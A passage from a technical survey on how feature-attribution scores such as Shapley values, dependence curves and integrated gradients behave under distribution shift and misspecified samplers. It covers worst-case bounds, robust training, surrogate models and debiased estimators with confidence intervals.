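In the binary example with $f=x_1$, suppose each feature equals 1 with probability 0.5 and the two features match with probability 0.9. Across all joint distributions within a KL divergence of 0.005 from the fitted one, feature 2's score shifts by at most about 0.025. Bounding $v(\varnothing)$ and $v(\{2\})$ separately over the same distributions gives a looser bound of 0.046.

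In the formula, the shift in one $v(S)$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{P(X_S=x_S)}$, so rare inputs are more sensitive to errors in the fitted distribution. If the prediction is equally uncertain, the shift is ten times larger for known values that occur in 1% of the population than for values that everyone shares. For continuous features, the probability is zero and the formula doesn't apply. A ball around the joint distribution then doesn't limit the conditional distribution at a single point, so the analyst has to put a ball around each conditional distribution or assume some smoothness.

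### Choosing a perturbation instead of searching for the worst

Some methods avoid the worst-case search by having the analyst choose a change, such as a higher average age. They then find the smallest perturbation of the data that produces it and record how the model's predictions change. The output is a curve for each feature, not a Shapley value.

Bachoc, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Entropic Variable Projection for Model Explainability and Interretability*, measure the size of the perturbation by KL divergence. They prove that the closest distribution with a mean of $t$ for feature $j$ keeps all the original rows and gives row $i$ a weight proportional to $e^{\xi x_{ij}}$. The number $\xi$ minimises a convex function,

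$$\ln\Bigl(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{\xi x_{ij}}\Bigr)-\xi t.$$

This is the same exponential reweighting as in the KL worst case, except that the weights depend on the feature instead of the prediction. For three people aged 20, 40 and 60, raising the average age from 40 to 50 changes their weights from a third each to 0.12, 0.27 and 0.62. The target average must lie between the lowest and highest observed values. The method needs no new predictions, so the computation for studying every feature grows only with the number of rows times the number of features.

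To compare features on different scales, Bachoc and colleagues use a stress parameter $\tau$. A feature's mean moves to the feature's 5% quantile at $\tau=-1$, does not change at $\tau=0$, and moves to the 95% quantile at $\tau=1$. They trained a logistic regression, a boosted-tree model and a random forest on 25,600 people from the Adult census data, then shifted the means of five numerical features in a test set of 6,400. Raising the average years of education increased the share of people the models predicted to have high incomes, while raising the average age increased it only up to a point. The models made more errors when average education or weekly working hours rose.

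They also stressed each of the 784 pixels in 10,000 images of handwritten digits, which took about 9 seconds on a laptop. Averaging SHAP scores over the test images of a single digit took about 10 hours. This comparison makes their method look better than it should, though, because SHAP explains every image separately, while their method only describes the test set as a whole.

Monteiro and Loubes (2026), in *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations*, replace KL divergence with a Wasserstein distance based on squared movement. Their method moves the rows instead of reweighting them. A row $y$ moves to the point $x$ that minimises

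$$\|x-y\|^2-\lambda\,\Phi(x),$$

where $\Phi$ is the quantity whose average the analyst wants to change, and $\lambda$ is set so that the average hits its target. If $\Phi$ is a single feature, every row moves by the same amount. The three people above become 30, 50 and 70 years old. For more complicated choices of $\Phi$, Monteiro and Loubes suggest gradient descent.

Reweighting rows and moving them treat dependence differently, much as conditional and marginal removal do. Suppose the model is $f=x_1$, the two features are standard normal with positive correlation $\rho$, and the mean of feature 2 is raised by $\delta$. Reweighting gives more weight to rows with high values of both features, so the average prediction rises by $\rho\delta$. Moving the rows doesn't change $x_1$, so the average prediction stays the same.

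Adding a constant to a variable preserves correlations but can break other relationships, so the perturbed data that Monteiro and Loubes describe as realistic can include impossible rows. If $X_2=X_1^2$, for example, raising $X_1$ by 1 moves the row $(2,4)$ to $(3,4)$, which can't occur. Bachoc and colleagues had rejected stepwise changes to a single variable for a similar reason. Reweighting never creates an impossible row, but it can't show how a model treats cases missing from the data.

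On the Adult data, education was the most influential feature for a boosted-tree model under both methods, though reweighting produced larger responses. For age, moving the rows gave a peak in middle age, while reweighting gave a steady rise. Monteiro and Loubes call the peak more realistic, but nobody knows the correct curve, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better. Shifting either age or education changed nearly 10% of the predicted labels, and brightening the images in a clothing data set changed almost 20%.

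Raising average capital gains also increased the ratio of women's to men's rates of predicted high income, so the unchanged classifier looked fairer. A slightly altered sample could mislead an auditor in this way. The method cannot measure accuracy after a shift, because the moved rows have no true labels.

### How far feature-effect curves move in practice

Baniecki and colleagues tested how much changing the data can change an explanation while the model stays fixed. They studied conditional dependence curves and their counterpart under marginal removal, partial dependence curves. The models were neural networks trained on credit data (74% accuracy), diabetes data (77%) and synthetic data (92%). For each model, they examined the curves at three quantiles for the most important feature, the least important one and one in between.

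They perturbed two other important features, either by adding random noise or by using a genetic algorithm. The algorithm kept a population of 100 altered data sets and, over 200 rounds, combined and changed those that pushed the chosen point on the curve closest to 0 or 1. It replaced any value outside the feature's observed range. They then compared how far the curve moved with the total variation distance between the original and altered data.

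The algorithm could usually change the curve drastically on the diabetes data, which have just 768 rows, but often could not change it much on the synthetic data. Partial dependence was more robust on average than conditional dependence, although the theoretical bound has the same form for both. This is probably because the conditional curve averages only over rows with similar values of the feature, so each altered row has more effect.

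The genetic algorithm may not have found the most damaging data set, so its results are lower limits on the worst case, while the theoretical bound is an upper limit. Baniecki and colleagues also warn that their estimates of total variation distance and of the conditional distributions are prone to error, which makes the gap between the two limits hard to judge.

They derived another bound for accumulated local effects, curves that add up the model's average slope from the lowest value of a feature to the current one. Here the bound is

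$$2L\,(x_j-x_{\min})\cdot\mathrm{TV},$$

where TV is the largest distance between the true and fitted conditional distributions along the way. It grows from left to right because each point on the curve inherits the errors of the points before it. These curves also changed much less than the other two when the researchers added noise to the networks' weights. That isn't a clear advantage, since an explanation should change when the model does.

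### Choosing the radius

The usefulness of a worst-case range depends on the choice of radius. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, derive a radius from the sample size. For many smooth quantities, the range over a KL ball of radius $3.84/(2n)$ around the $n$ observed rows contains the true value about 95% of the time in large samples. This result does not require the ball to contain the true distribution.

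With 1,000 rows, the radius is 0.0019. The square-root formula gives a shift of $1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt{1000}$, which is the usual 95% margin for an average and covers only sampling noise. In the earlier kernel example with a bandwidth of 0.5, this rule would give a margin of about 0.12, while the structural error was 0.32.

Allowing for misspecification requires other evidence. The classifier test for distribution drift gives a lower limit on the total variation distance, and entropic projection can give one on the KL divergence. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (Amoukou, Albini and colleagues, 2026) uses entropic projection to estimate a model's accuracy on new data without labels, by reweighting old rows until the histograms of the features and predictions match those of the new data. An analyst could reweight a sampler's hybrid rows to match real rows in the same way. The reweighted rows would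 have the smallest KL divergence from the sampler of any distribution with those histograms, so the real data's divergence from the sampler must be at least that large.

Matching averages alone could miss a serious error. Amoukou and colleagues point out that a feature that is either $-1$ or $1$ can have the same mean as one that is either $-2$ or $2$, but only the second can exceed a model's threshold of 1.5.

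These are minimum radii, and they describe the average row. In the earlier gene-variant example, using the joint divergence as the radius for a carrier would give an upper bound of about 0.16 on $v(\{1\})$, but the correct value is 0.9. Rare groups need their own radius, but there is often too little data to estimate it.

Gotoh and colleagues object to fixing a confidence level in advance, because the level is then chosen without considering the data or the purpose. They prefer to trace how the result changes as the ball grows. An analyst can do this for attributions by reporting the smallest radius at which a conclusion fails. In the binary example with $f=x_1$ and a fitted probability of 0.9, feature 2's score stays positive for any total variation radius below 0.4. Feature 1 scores at least as high as feature 2 at every radius, because the difference between them is $1-v(\{2\})$, which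 can't be negative.

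## Training models so that their attributions stay stable

The worst-case ranges in the previous section are calculated for a fixed model. A developer who still controls the training can instead try to build a model whose attributions change little when the data change. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced this approach for image classifiers, where an invisible change to an image can move the attribution to entirely different pixels without changing the prediction.

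### Penalising the worst change in attribution

Their method uses integrated gradients, an attribution for models that have a derivative. To explain how $f$ changes between a starting input $a$ and an input $b$, it follows the straight line from one to the other and adds up each feature's effect along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(a,b)=(b_i-a_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(a+t(b-a)\bigr)\,dt.$$

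The scores sum to $f(b)-f(a)$, a property called completeness. For the earlier example $f=x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, they equal the Shapley values with $a$ as the fixed baseline. Neither requires a conditional distribution.

During training, Chen and colleagues apply integrated gradients to the loss $\ell$ instead of the prediction. For each training row, they search within a distance $\varepsilon$ for the input $x'$ that makes the attributions of the change in loss as large as possible, then penalise their size:

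$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E\Bigl[\ell(X,Y)+\lambda\max_{\|x'-X\|\le\varepsilon}\bigl\|\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(X,x')\bigr\|_1\Bigr].$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The 1-norm adds up absolute scores, so scores of $+3$ and $-3$ count as 6. In a plain sum they would cancel, and by completeness the penalty would equal $\ell(x',Y)-\ell(X,Y)$. With this sum and $\lambda=1$, the objective would be the average of the worst nearby loss. Minimizing that average is adversarial training, a standard way to make predictions robust to small changes in the input. Adversarial training therefore controls attributions only weakly, because large changes of opposite sign can cancel.

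In a one-layer model such as logistic regression, the two objectives are identical if each feature can move by up to $\varepsilon$. The worst $x'$ moves every feature in the direction that raises the loss, so the attributions all have the same sign and don't cancel when summed.

A second version of the objective limits the shift in the whole distribution:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_P[\ell]+\lambda\sup_{Q,\,M}\Bigl\{\mathbb E_M\bigl\|\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(Z,Z')\bigr\|_1\;:\;\mathbb E_M[c(Z,Z')]\le r\Bigr\}.$$

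$M$ pairs each draw $Z$ from the data distribution $P$ with a draw $Z'$ from a shifted distribution $Q$, and $c$ measures the size of the move from $Z$ to $Z'$. Only the average of $c$ is limited, to at most $r$, so $Q$ lies in a Wasserstein ball around $P$ and a few rows can move a long way. With a plain sum and $\lambda=1$, this version reduces to minimising the worst expected loss over the ball. Chen and colleagues proved that if a penalty per unit of movement replaces the limit $r$, the search splits into a separate search for each row. Because the result closely resembles the first version, they tested only the first version in their experiments.

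### Accuracy, stability and later methods

The experiments covered handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB) and flowers. An attack altered each correctly classified test image to change its integrated gradients without changing the prediction. The researchers measured how many of the 100 most important pixels (1,000 for flowers) remained in that group, and the rank correlation between the attribution scores before and after the attack. The table compares ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with the attribution penalty added.

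| Data | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: adversarial | Accuracy: with penalty | Pixel overlap: ordinary | Pixel overlap: adversarial | Pixel overlap: with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 98.4% | 98.3% | 46.6% | 62.6% | 72.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.9% | 85.7% | 85.4% | 39.0% | 46.1% | 72.1% |
| GTSRB | 98.6% | 97.6% | 95.7% | 54.2% | 68.9% | 74.0% |
| Flowers | 86.8% | 83.8% | 82.4% | 8.1% | 55.9% | 66.3% |

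Adversarial training alone produced most of the improvement in overlap on every data set except Fashion-MNIST. The combined method lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 5.4 percentage points compared with ordinary training, which is more than the "very small drop" that Chen and colleagues describe. The optimisation also worked poorly. In one version trained on MNIST, the ordinary loss was about 1 when training stopped, while the attribution term was still between 10 and 20. The penalty requires second derivatives, which made training unstable in deeper networks.

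Later regularisers improved on these results. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020) raised the overlap on Fashion-MNIST from 72.1% to 81.5% at the same accuracy, and on GTSRB from 74.0% to 77.2% with accuracy about 2 points higher. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) compared several methods on 500 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The original penalty gave the most stable attributions there, but it took longer to train with and reduced accuracy more than the alternatives.

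An explicit penalty may not be necessary. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, trained networks on photographs from ten classes. They measured sensitivity as the largest change in the direction of the attributions under a small attack, on a scale from 0 to 2. For a ResNet-50 network, ordinary training gave a sensitivity of 0.61 and 77% accuracy. Penalising the input gradients reduced sensitivity to 0.11 and raised accuracy to 84%, but training took about four times as long. Using a larger learning rate gave 0.10 and 83% without the extra training time. The gains often did not extend to attributions based on a transformer's attention weights.

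One of their comparisons shows why stability is a poor goal by itself. Replacing the network's activation functions with smoother ones after training cut the sensitivity to 0.00, but accuracy fell to 10%, the same as random guessing among ten classes.

### Weight decay

Lin and colleagues tested a simpler remedy, weight decay, for the removal-based scores that, unlike integrated gradients, depend on conditional distributions. Weight decay penalises large weights during training. Their bound on how far the scores can move with the input grows with the model's Lipschitz constant $L$. For a typical network, $L$ is at most the product of the layers' spectral norms, and each spectral norm is at most the square root of the sum of the layer's squared weights. Smaller weights therefore lower this upper limit on $L$.

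They trained fully connected networks to predict whether a white wine was rated above 6, using 4,898 wines, 11 features, and five levels of weight decay from 0 to 0.01. They computed exact Shapley values over all 2,048 coalitions for 500 test wines, then moved each input by a distance of 0.1, 0.5, 1 or 2 in ten random directions and recomputed the values. For conditional removal, they drew 250 samples from a conditional variational autoencoder.

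More weight decay led to smaller changes in the scores under baseline, marginal and conditional removal, with little effect on accuracy. The researchers found similar results with correlations, which ignore the size of the scores, so the effect doesn't seem to come only from weight decay shrinking the predictions and thus all the scores. They also found the same pattern in networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and larger photographs, although on these networks they tested only baseline removal. For the larger photographs, strong weight decay reduced accuracy.

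The wine experiment used the same fitted sampler before and after each change, so it measured how much the scores moved and would not reveal an error that the sampler made at both inputs.

### Smoothness and a wrong conditional distribution

A smoother model can still reduce the harm from a bad sampler. The Wasserstein bound on the error in $v(S)$ is proportional to $L$, so halving $L$ halves the bound for every coalition and sampler, even if we don't know what is wrong with the sampler.

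The benefit is largest for models whose predictions change abruptly. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.99, an error of 0.2 in the sampler's mean caused an error of 0.52 in $v(S)$ for a tree that jumped from 0 to 1. A model that climbs steadily from 0 to 1 over a distance of 4 has $L=0.25$, so the same sampler error would cause an error of at most $0.25\times0.2=0.05$.

Training that only scales the model down reduces the absolute error in its attributions but not the relative error. In the earlier example with $f=2x_1$, a wrong correlation changed feature 2's score from 0.8 to 0.6. With $f=x_1$, the same wrong correlation changes the score from 0.4 to 0.3. The error is half as large, but the score is still 25% too low.

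Chen and colleagues' attribution penalty has a similar but more local effect. By completeness, small attributions imply a small change in the loss, so the penalty encourages smoothness within $\varepsilon$ of the training rows. A misspecified sampler may draw points much further from those rows, where the penalty had no influence.

Training for stable attributions does not correct the conditional distribution, and a wrong distribution can even make the scores look more stable. In the earlier example with $X_2=X_1^2$ and the smooth model $f=x_2$, feature 1's correct conditional score is $\frac12(x_1^2-1)$, which rises from 1.5 at $x_1=2$ to about 1.7 at $x_1=2.1$. The Gaussian sampler gives it a score of zero at both inputs, so an analyst who chose the more stable scores would choose the wrong ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a robust attribution is not necessarily correct, although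 they argue that nobody should trust a model with brittle attributions.

### Surrogates fitted to the worst shift

When the model can't be retrained, an analyst can apply robust training to a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the original, such as a linear model or a short list of rules. The surrogate's coefficients or rules serve as the explanation. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) starts with an example of two perfectly correlated features. The original model uses only $x_2$, but a surrogate that uses only $x_1$ makes the same prediction on every real row. If the features later become independent, the surrogate's predictions no longer match the model's.

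Their method, ROPE, chooses the surrogate $E$ that solves

$$\min_E\;\mathbb E\Bigl[\max_{u\in U}\;\mathrm{loss}\bigl(E(X+u),\,f(X+u)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The set $U$ limits how far each feature can move and how far all features can move combined. Ideally, the analyst would find the single shift $u$ that is worst for the whole population, but this is hard to compute. ROPE instead lets each row have its own worst shift, which gives an upper bound on the loss from the worst single shift. These row-specific shifts also separate features that usually move together, which a single shift would not do.

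In a linear version of the example, let $f=x_2$ and let the surrogate be $ax_1+(1-a)x_2$. When the features are equal, the surrogate equals $f$ for every $a$. If one feature moves by $u$ and the other doesn't, the error is $|a|u$, so the robust choice is $a=0$, and the surrogate uses only $x_2$, as the model does. Marginal removal gives the same answer and has the same weakness on unrealistic inputs.

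Lakkaraju and colleagues tested ROPE on a neural network's predictions for defendants on bail, school students and hospital patients. They built each explanation on data from one state, school district or county and tested it on another. The table shows fidelity, the share of cases where the explanation's prediction matched the network's. LIME fits linear models near individual inputs, and MUSE produces rules.

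| Explanation | Bail: original | Bail: shifted | School: original | School: shifted | Health: original | Health: shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| SHAP | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| MUSE | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| ROPE, one logistic regression | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| ROPE, several logistic regressions | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
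| ROPE, several rule sets | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

Fidelity fell by 12–23% for the older methods and by at most 7% for ROPE. A small drop does not guarantee high fidelity, however. The single logistic regression lost almost nothing on the bail data, but its fidelity started so low that LIME and SHAP were still better after the shift. The versions with several local surrogates were better both before and after it. In a test with synthetic data, changing the correlations between features reduced ROPE's fidelity by less than 10%, and the other methods lost more.

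### Why no simple surrogate is safe under every shift

Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, proved a limit on what any such method can achieve. Suppose that the surrogate's average loss is within $\varepsilon_0$ of the true model's, but that in some region $A$ it is higher by at least $\gamma$ on average. Now draw a share $\alpha$ of the population from $A$ and the rest as before. The total variation distance from the original population is at most $\alpha$, and the surrogate's excess loss is at least

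$$\alpha\gamma-\varepsilon_0.$$

The proof adds two parts. The draws from $A$ contribute at least $\alpha\gamma$, and the others can offset this by at most $(1-\alpha)\varepsilon_0$.

A small shift in the data can make a surrogate disagree much more often with the model it imitates. If the two disagree on a set $A$ containing 5% of rows, replacing a random tenth of the population with rows drawn from $A$ raises the disagreement to $0.9\times0.05+0.1=14.5\%$. The total variation distance between the original and new populations is only 0.095.

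Li calls the required shift modest, but its size depends on how concentrated the errors are. With $\varepsilon_0=0.01$, forcing an excess loss of 0.1 requires $\alpha=0.22$ if $\gamma=0.5$, and $\alpha=0.55$ if $\gamma=0.2$. The theorem is compatible with ROPE's results because ROPE protects only against the movements in $U$. ROPE minimises an average over the original population, so a shift that makes badly explained rows more common can still worsen its performance.

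### Selecting image regions and features under shift

Some recent methods aim only to keep the selection of important inputs reliable under distribution shift. *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts* (Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes one that doesn't require retraining the network. It explains an image by choosing a small set of its regions one at a time. The method adds random noise to the network's weights, measures how strongly the output responds at each layer, and compares these responses with those for training images. Unusual responses lower a region's confidence score, which makes the method less likely to choose it.

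Insertion tests the chosen regions by adding them in order of importance and tracking the predicted probability of the class. With one way of dividing the images, the score rose from 0.725 to 0.737 on the original bird photographs, from 0.523 to 0.556 on another bird collection, and from 0.311 to 0.349 on pictures of non-animals. The gains were larger on the two unfamiliar collections, but their scores remained far below those for the original photographs. Part of that gap may reflect lower confidence in the predictions. In object detection, insertion results also improved, but deletion results got worse in seven of eight comparisons. Deletion removes the important regions, which should make the score fall sharply. The method therefore helps to find useful evidence in unfamiliar images, but it does not guarantee finding the right evidence.

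*Safe Distributionally Robust Feature Selection under Covariate Shift* (Hanada, Akahane and colleagues, 2026) does offer a guarantee, but for a narrower problem. A manufacturer must decide which sensors to build into a device before knowing where customers will use it. Each customer will then fit a sparse linear model (one with many zero coefficients) to local conditions. Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes but the outcome's dependence on them does not, so the paper represents each environment by reweighting the rows of the original data. Each weight can vary between $1-\delta$ and $1+\delta$, and the total weight stays fixed.

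In such a model, a feature's coefficient is zero if its weighted association with the prediction errors is below the penalty $\lambda$. Hanada and colleagues derive an upper limit on this association that holds for all allowed weights. If the limit is below $\lambda$, no customer's optimal model would use the feature, and the manufacturer can leave the sensor out. The method never discards a feature that an allowed environment requires, but it may keep unnecessary ones. For example, if two sensors always give identical readings and one is required, the method keeps both because their associations with the errors are identical.

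On 16 data sets, the method could remove fewer features as the allowed shift grew. But the tested shifts were tiny. The row weights could change by at most 1 in total, which moves half of one row's share of the probability. For the housing data, which has 506 rows, the total variation distance is at most about 0.001. The guarantee also requires a sparse linear model fitted to the original rows, so it does not cover environments that produce new combinations of readings.

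## Estimators that cancel first-order errors

Analysts can often calculate a global importance score with any of several formulas, which agree only when the conditional distribution is right. With some of these formulas, a small error in the distribution causes a much smaller error in the score. Statisticians developed this idea for problems such as estimating a policy's effect while adjusting for many other variables. In those problems, the adjustment is a nuisance function, which the analyst must estimate to get the answer. For conditional importance, the nuisance functions are the conditional means $v(S)$.

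### Different formulas for the same importance

In the earlier example, $f=2x_1$ and the two standard normal features have a correlation of 0.8, which the analyst estimates as 0.6. Suppose the value function is $V(S)=-\mathbb E[(f(X)-v(S))^2]$, as in Gnasso's work. Knowing feature 2 alone lowers the mean squared error from 4 to $4(1-0.8^2)=1.44$, and learning it after feature 1 adds nothing. Feature 2's true importance is therefore $\frac12(4-1.44)=1.28$.

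With the wrong correlation, the analyst estimates $v(\{2\})$ as $1.2x_2$ instead of $1.6x_2$. Calculating everything under the fitted distribution gives a mean squared error of $4(1-0.6^2)=2.56$ and an importance of 0.72. If the analyst instead uses $1.2x_2$ only as a prediction and measures its mean squared error on real rows, the error is 1.60 and the importance is 1.20.

| Fitted correlation | Importance under the fitted distribution | Importance from squared error on real rows | Local score at $(1,1)$ |
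|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (correct) | 1.28 | 1.28 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | 1.26 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 1.20 | 0.60 |

Halving the error in the correlation from 0.2 to 0.1 cuts the error in the third column from 0.08 to 0.02, because that error is second-order (proportional to the square of the nuisance error). The errors in the other two columns are first-order, so they fall by only about half.

Using real rows is not enough by itself. The reduction in squared error equals the variance of $v(\{2\})$ when $v(\{2\})$ is correct, so an analyst might measure that variance on real rows instead. But the variance of $1.2x_2$ is 1.44, which again gives an importance of 0.72.

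### Neyman orthogonality

The property that separates these formulas is Neyman orthogonality, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, define it for a score $m(W;\theta,\eta)$, a formula for one row of data $W$ whose average is zero at the true target $\theta_0$ and the true nuisance $\eta_0$. The score is orthogonal if

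$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\lambda}\,\mathbb E\bigl[m(W;\theta_0,\eta_0+\lambda h)\bigr]\Big|_{\lambda=0}=0$$

for every direction $h$ in which the nuisance estimate could be wrong. A small step away from the truth then has no first-order effect on the average.

Squared error on real rows passes this test. By the earlier identity for squared error, replacing $v(S)$ with $v(S)+\lambda h$, where $h$ is any function of the known features, raises the expected loss by exactly $\lambda^2\,\mathbb E[h^2]$, which has no term linear in $\lambda$. The variance formula fails because $\mathbb E[(v+\lambda h)^2]$ contains the term $2\lambda\,\mathbb E[vh]$.

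An analyst can repair the variance formula by adding $2\,\mathbb E[\hat v(f-\hat v)]$, which is zero when $\hat v$ is correct. In the example, this correction is 0.96, so the total is $1.44+0.96=2.40$ and the importance is 1.20. Many orthogonal scores likewise add a correction, computed from prediction errors, to a direct estimate.

Loss-based importance needs no correction because the true conditional mean minimises the loss, and the slope at a minimum is zero, so small errors in estimating that mean have no first-order effect on the loss. In *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020) use this argument for a broad class of performance measures, including $R^2$ and the area under the ROC curve. They explain the real outcome $Y$, not a given model, and define a feature's importance as the performance that the best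 possible predictor loses without it.

Williamson and Feng (2020), in *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, extend the method to Shapley values by drawing random coalitions with the Shapley weights and fitting a model to the features in each. Under squared error, the best prediction of $Y$ from the features in $S$ is a conditional mean, although Gnasso describes this line of work as closely tied to marginal removal. With $f(X)$ as the outcome, regressions alone would give Gnasso's conditional importance divided by the variance of the predictions.

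### Cross-fitting

With an orthogonal estimator, the analyst still needs to evaluate $\hat v$ on rows not used to fit it, as with the gap used to rank estimators. Cross-fitting allows this while using every row for both fitting and evaluation. The analyst splits the rows into, say, three folds, fits $\hat v$ on two of them and measures squared errors on the third. The analyst repeats this with each fold held out and averages the errors over all rows.

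Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, combined orthogonal scores with cross-fitting into a general method. In their simulation with random forests, a non-orthogonal score gave a badly biased estimate of a treatment effect, while an orthogonal one was nearly unbiased. To show why cross-fitting is also needed, they use an artificial estimator that copies a small share, $N^{-1/2+\epsilon}$, of the noise in each of its $N$ training rows (2.5% when $\epsilon=0.1$ and $N=10{,}000$). The estimator's error shrinks almost as fast as sampling noise, but reusing the same rows for the final estimate creates a bias that grows relative to that noise in proportion to $N^{\epsilon}$, and cross-fitting removes this bias.

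Ahrens and colleagues found the same problem with boosted trees, a standard learning method. They simulated a treatment with no effect and 200 instruments, which are variables that can influence the outcome only through the treatment. Only six of the instruments carried any signal. With an orthogonal score but no cross-fitting, the average estimate was 0.37, and none of the 95% confidence intervals contained zero. With cross-fitting, the average was $-0.02$, and 96% of the intervals contained zero.

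### How accurate the nuisance estimate must be

The squared nuisance error still has to be small compared with sampling noise, which shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$. The usual condition is therefore that the error in $\hat v$ shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$. With 10,000 rows, for example, $n^{-1/4}$ is 0.1, and its square is 0.01, which equals $n^{-1/2}$.

This requirement is much weaker than $n^{-1/2}$, but it can't always be met. Ahrens and colleagues note that no known method reaches $n^{-1/4}$ for a high-dimensional function without some simplifying structure, and that many guarantees don't cover machine learning programs run with default settings. For the kernel methods described earlier, the typical error shrinks like $n^{-2/(4+d)}$, which is fast enough only when there are three or fewer features.

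Even when the condition is met, the bias can shrink slowly relative to the sampling noise. If the error in $\hat v$ shrinks like $n^{-0.3}$, the ratio of the remaining bias to the sampling noise shrinks like $n^{-0.1}$, so a thousand times as much data would only halve it.

### Confidence intervals for conditional importance

Gnasso applies these ideas to conditional Shapley importance. The method fits a copula on two of three folds. For each held-out row, it estimates each conditional mean by drawing 20 sets of values for the removed features and averaging the model's predictions, then records the squared errors. It uses 30 random orders of the features instead of all coalitions. The importance is an average over rows, so its standard error is the standard deviation of the rows' contributions divided by $\sqrt n$.

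Using a small number of draws also biases the loss upward. The average of $B$ draws differs randomly from the conditional mean, which adds $\mathrm{Var}(f\mid X_S)/B$ to the squared error on average. Without this bias, the expected squared error under a correct sampler is the average of $\mathrm{Var}(f\mid X_S)$, so the bias multiplies every loss, and therefore every importance, by $1+1/B$. With 20 draws, all the importances are 5% too high.

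To remove this bias, Gnasso splits the draws into two batches with averages $\hat v^{(a)}$ and $\hat v^{(b)}$, and replaces the square by a product:

$$\bigl(f(x)-\hat v^{(a)}\bigr)\bigl(f(x)-\hat v^{(b)}\bigr).$$

The noise in the two batches is independent, so it averages to zero in the product. The result is correct on average for any number of draws, but only for the mean of the fitted distribution, so any error in that mean remains. Individual products can be negative, so the method sometimes gives a slightly negative importance to an irrelevant feature.

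The theorem behind the intervals assumes that the features have a continuous density that stays above some positive level on a bounded region. It also assumes that the errors in the copula, and in the model if the analyst is estimating it, shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, and that the rows' contributions have a finite, positive variance, which rules out a feature with zero importance. Gnasso acknowledges that the copula's rate is assumed and does not follow from known results on vine copulas. The proof also bounds the effect of a wrong $\hat v$ on each loss only to first order, but the identity for squared error above supplies the missing step.

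In the example, the interval would centre on 1.20, because the estimator averages squared errors over real rows. Gnasso instead remarks that when the copula family is wrong, the interval centres on the importance under the fitted distribution, which would be 0.72 here.

The difference also matters for Gnasso's KL bound, which covers the larger kind of error and grows with the square root of the divergence. For squared errors on real rows, combining the range bound, Pinsker's inequality and the chain rule gives

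$$|\hat\Psi_j-\Psi_j|\le\tfrac12R^2\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q),$$

where $\Psi_j$ is the true importance, $\hat\Psi_j$ is the value that the estimator approaches with a fixed sampler $q$, and $R$ is the range of the predictions. For a model that outputs probabilities, a divergence of 0.01 allows an error of at most 0.005. Gnasso's bound allows 0.57.

### Coverage in simulations

Gnasso tested the intervals on five standard normal features with $f=2x_1+x_2+x_3$ and 500 rows. When the features were independent, the 95% intervals contained the true importance in 91–96% of 100 repetitions. Replacing the fitted copula with an exact sampler gave almost the same coverage, 92–97%. Gaussian features are unbounded, so these simulations fall slightly outside the theorem's assumptions.

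The intervals did worse when features 1 and 2 were strongly correlated, even though the fitted Gaussian copula was the correct family in that case. The table shows the intervals' coverage over 60 repetitions.

| Correlation | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Feature 2 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.68 |

Another simulation added an independent feature to the running example, giving $f=2x_1+x_3$, and used a correlation of 0.8. The average estimates for features 1 and 2 were 2.77 and 1.25, close to the true 2.72 and 1.28. But the intervals contained the true values in only 77% and 70% of repetitions, so the estimates were much less certain than the intervals implied.

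### Why more data does not fix the near-collinear case

At a correlation of 0.9, coverage for feature 1 gets worse as the sample grows:

| Rows | Actual spread of the estimates | Average reported standard error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| 2,000 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.46 |

The reported error shrinks as it should, but the actual spread hardly changes. Gnasso attributes this to the copula, because when features are nearly collinear, the conditional distributions become almost degenerate and the nuisance error is no longer negligible.

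That explanation doesn't fit the size of the problem. A correlation of 0.9 estimated from 333 rows, two thirds of the smallest sample, has a standard error of about 0.01. By the identity for squared error, an error of this size changes the losses by less than 0.001, and the change would shrink with more data.

The random orders are a more likely cause. Adding feature 1 before feature 2 lowers the mean squared error by $(2+0.9)^2=8.41$, but adding it after feature 2 lowers the error by only $4(1-0.9^2)=0.76$. The true importance, 4.585, is the average of the two, so the estimate depends on how often feature 1 comes first.

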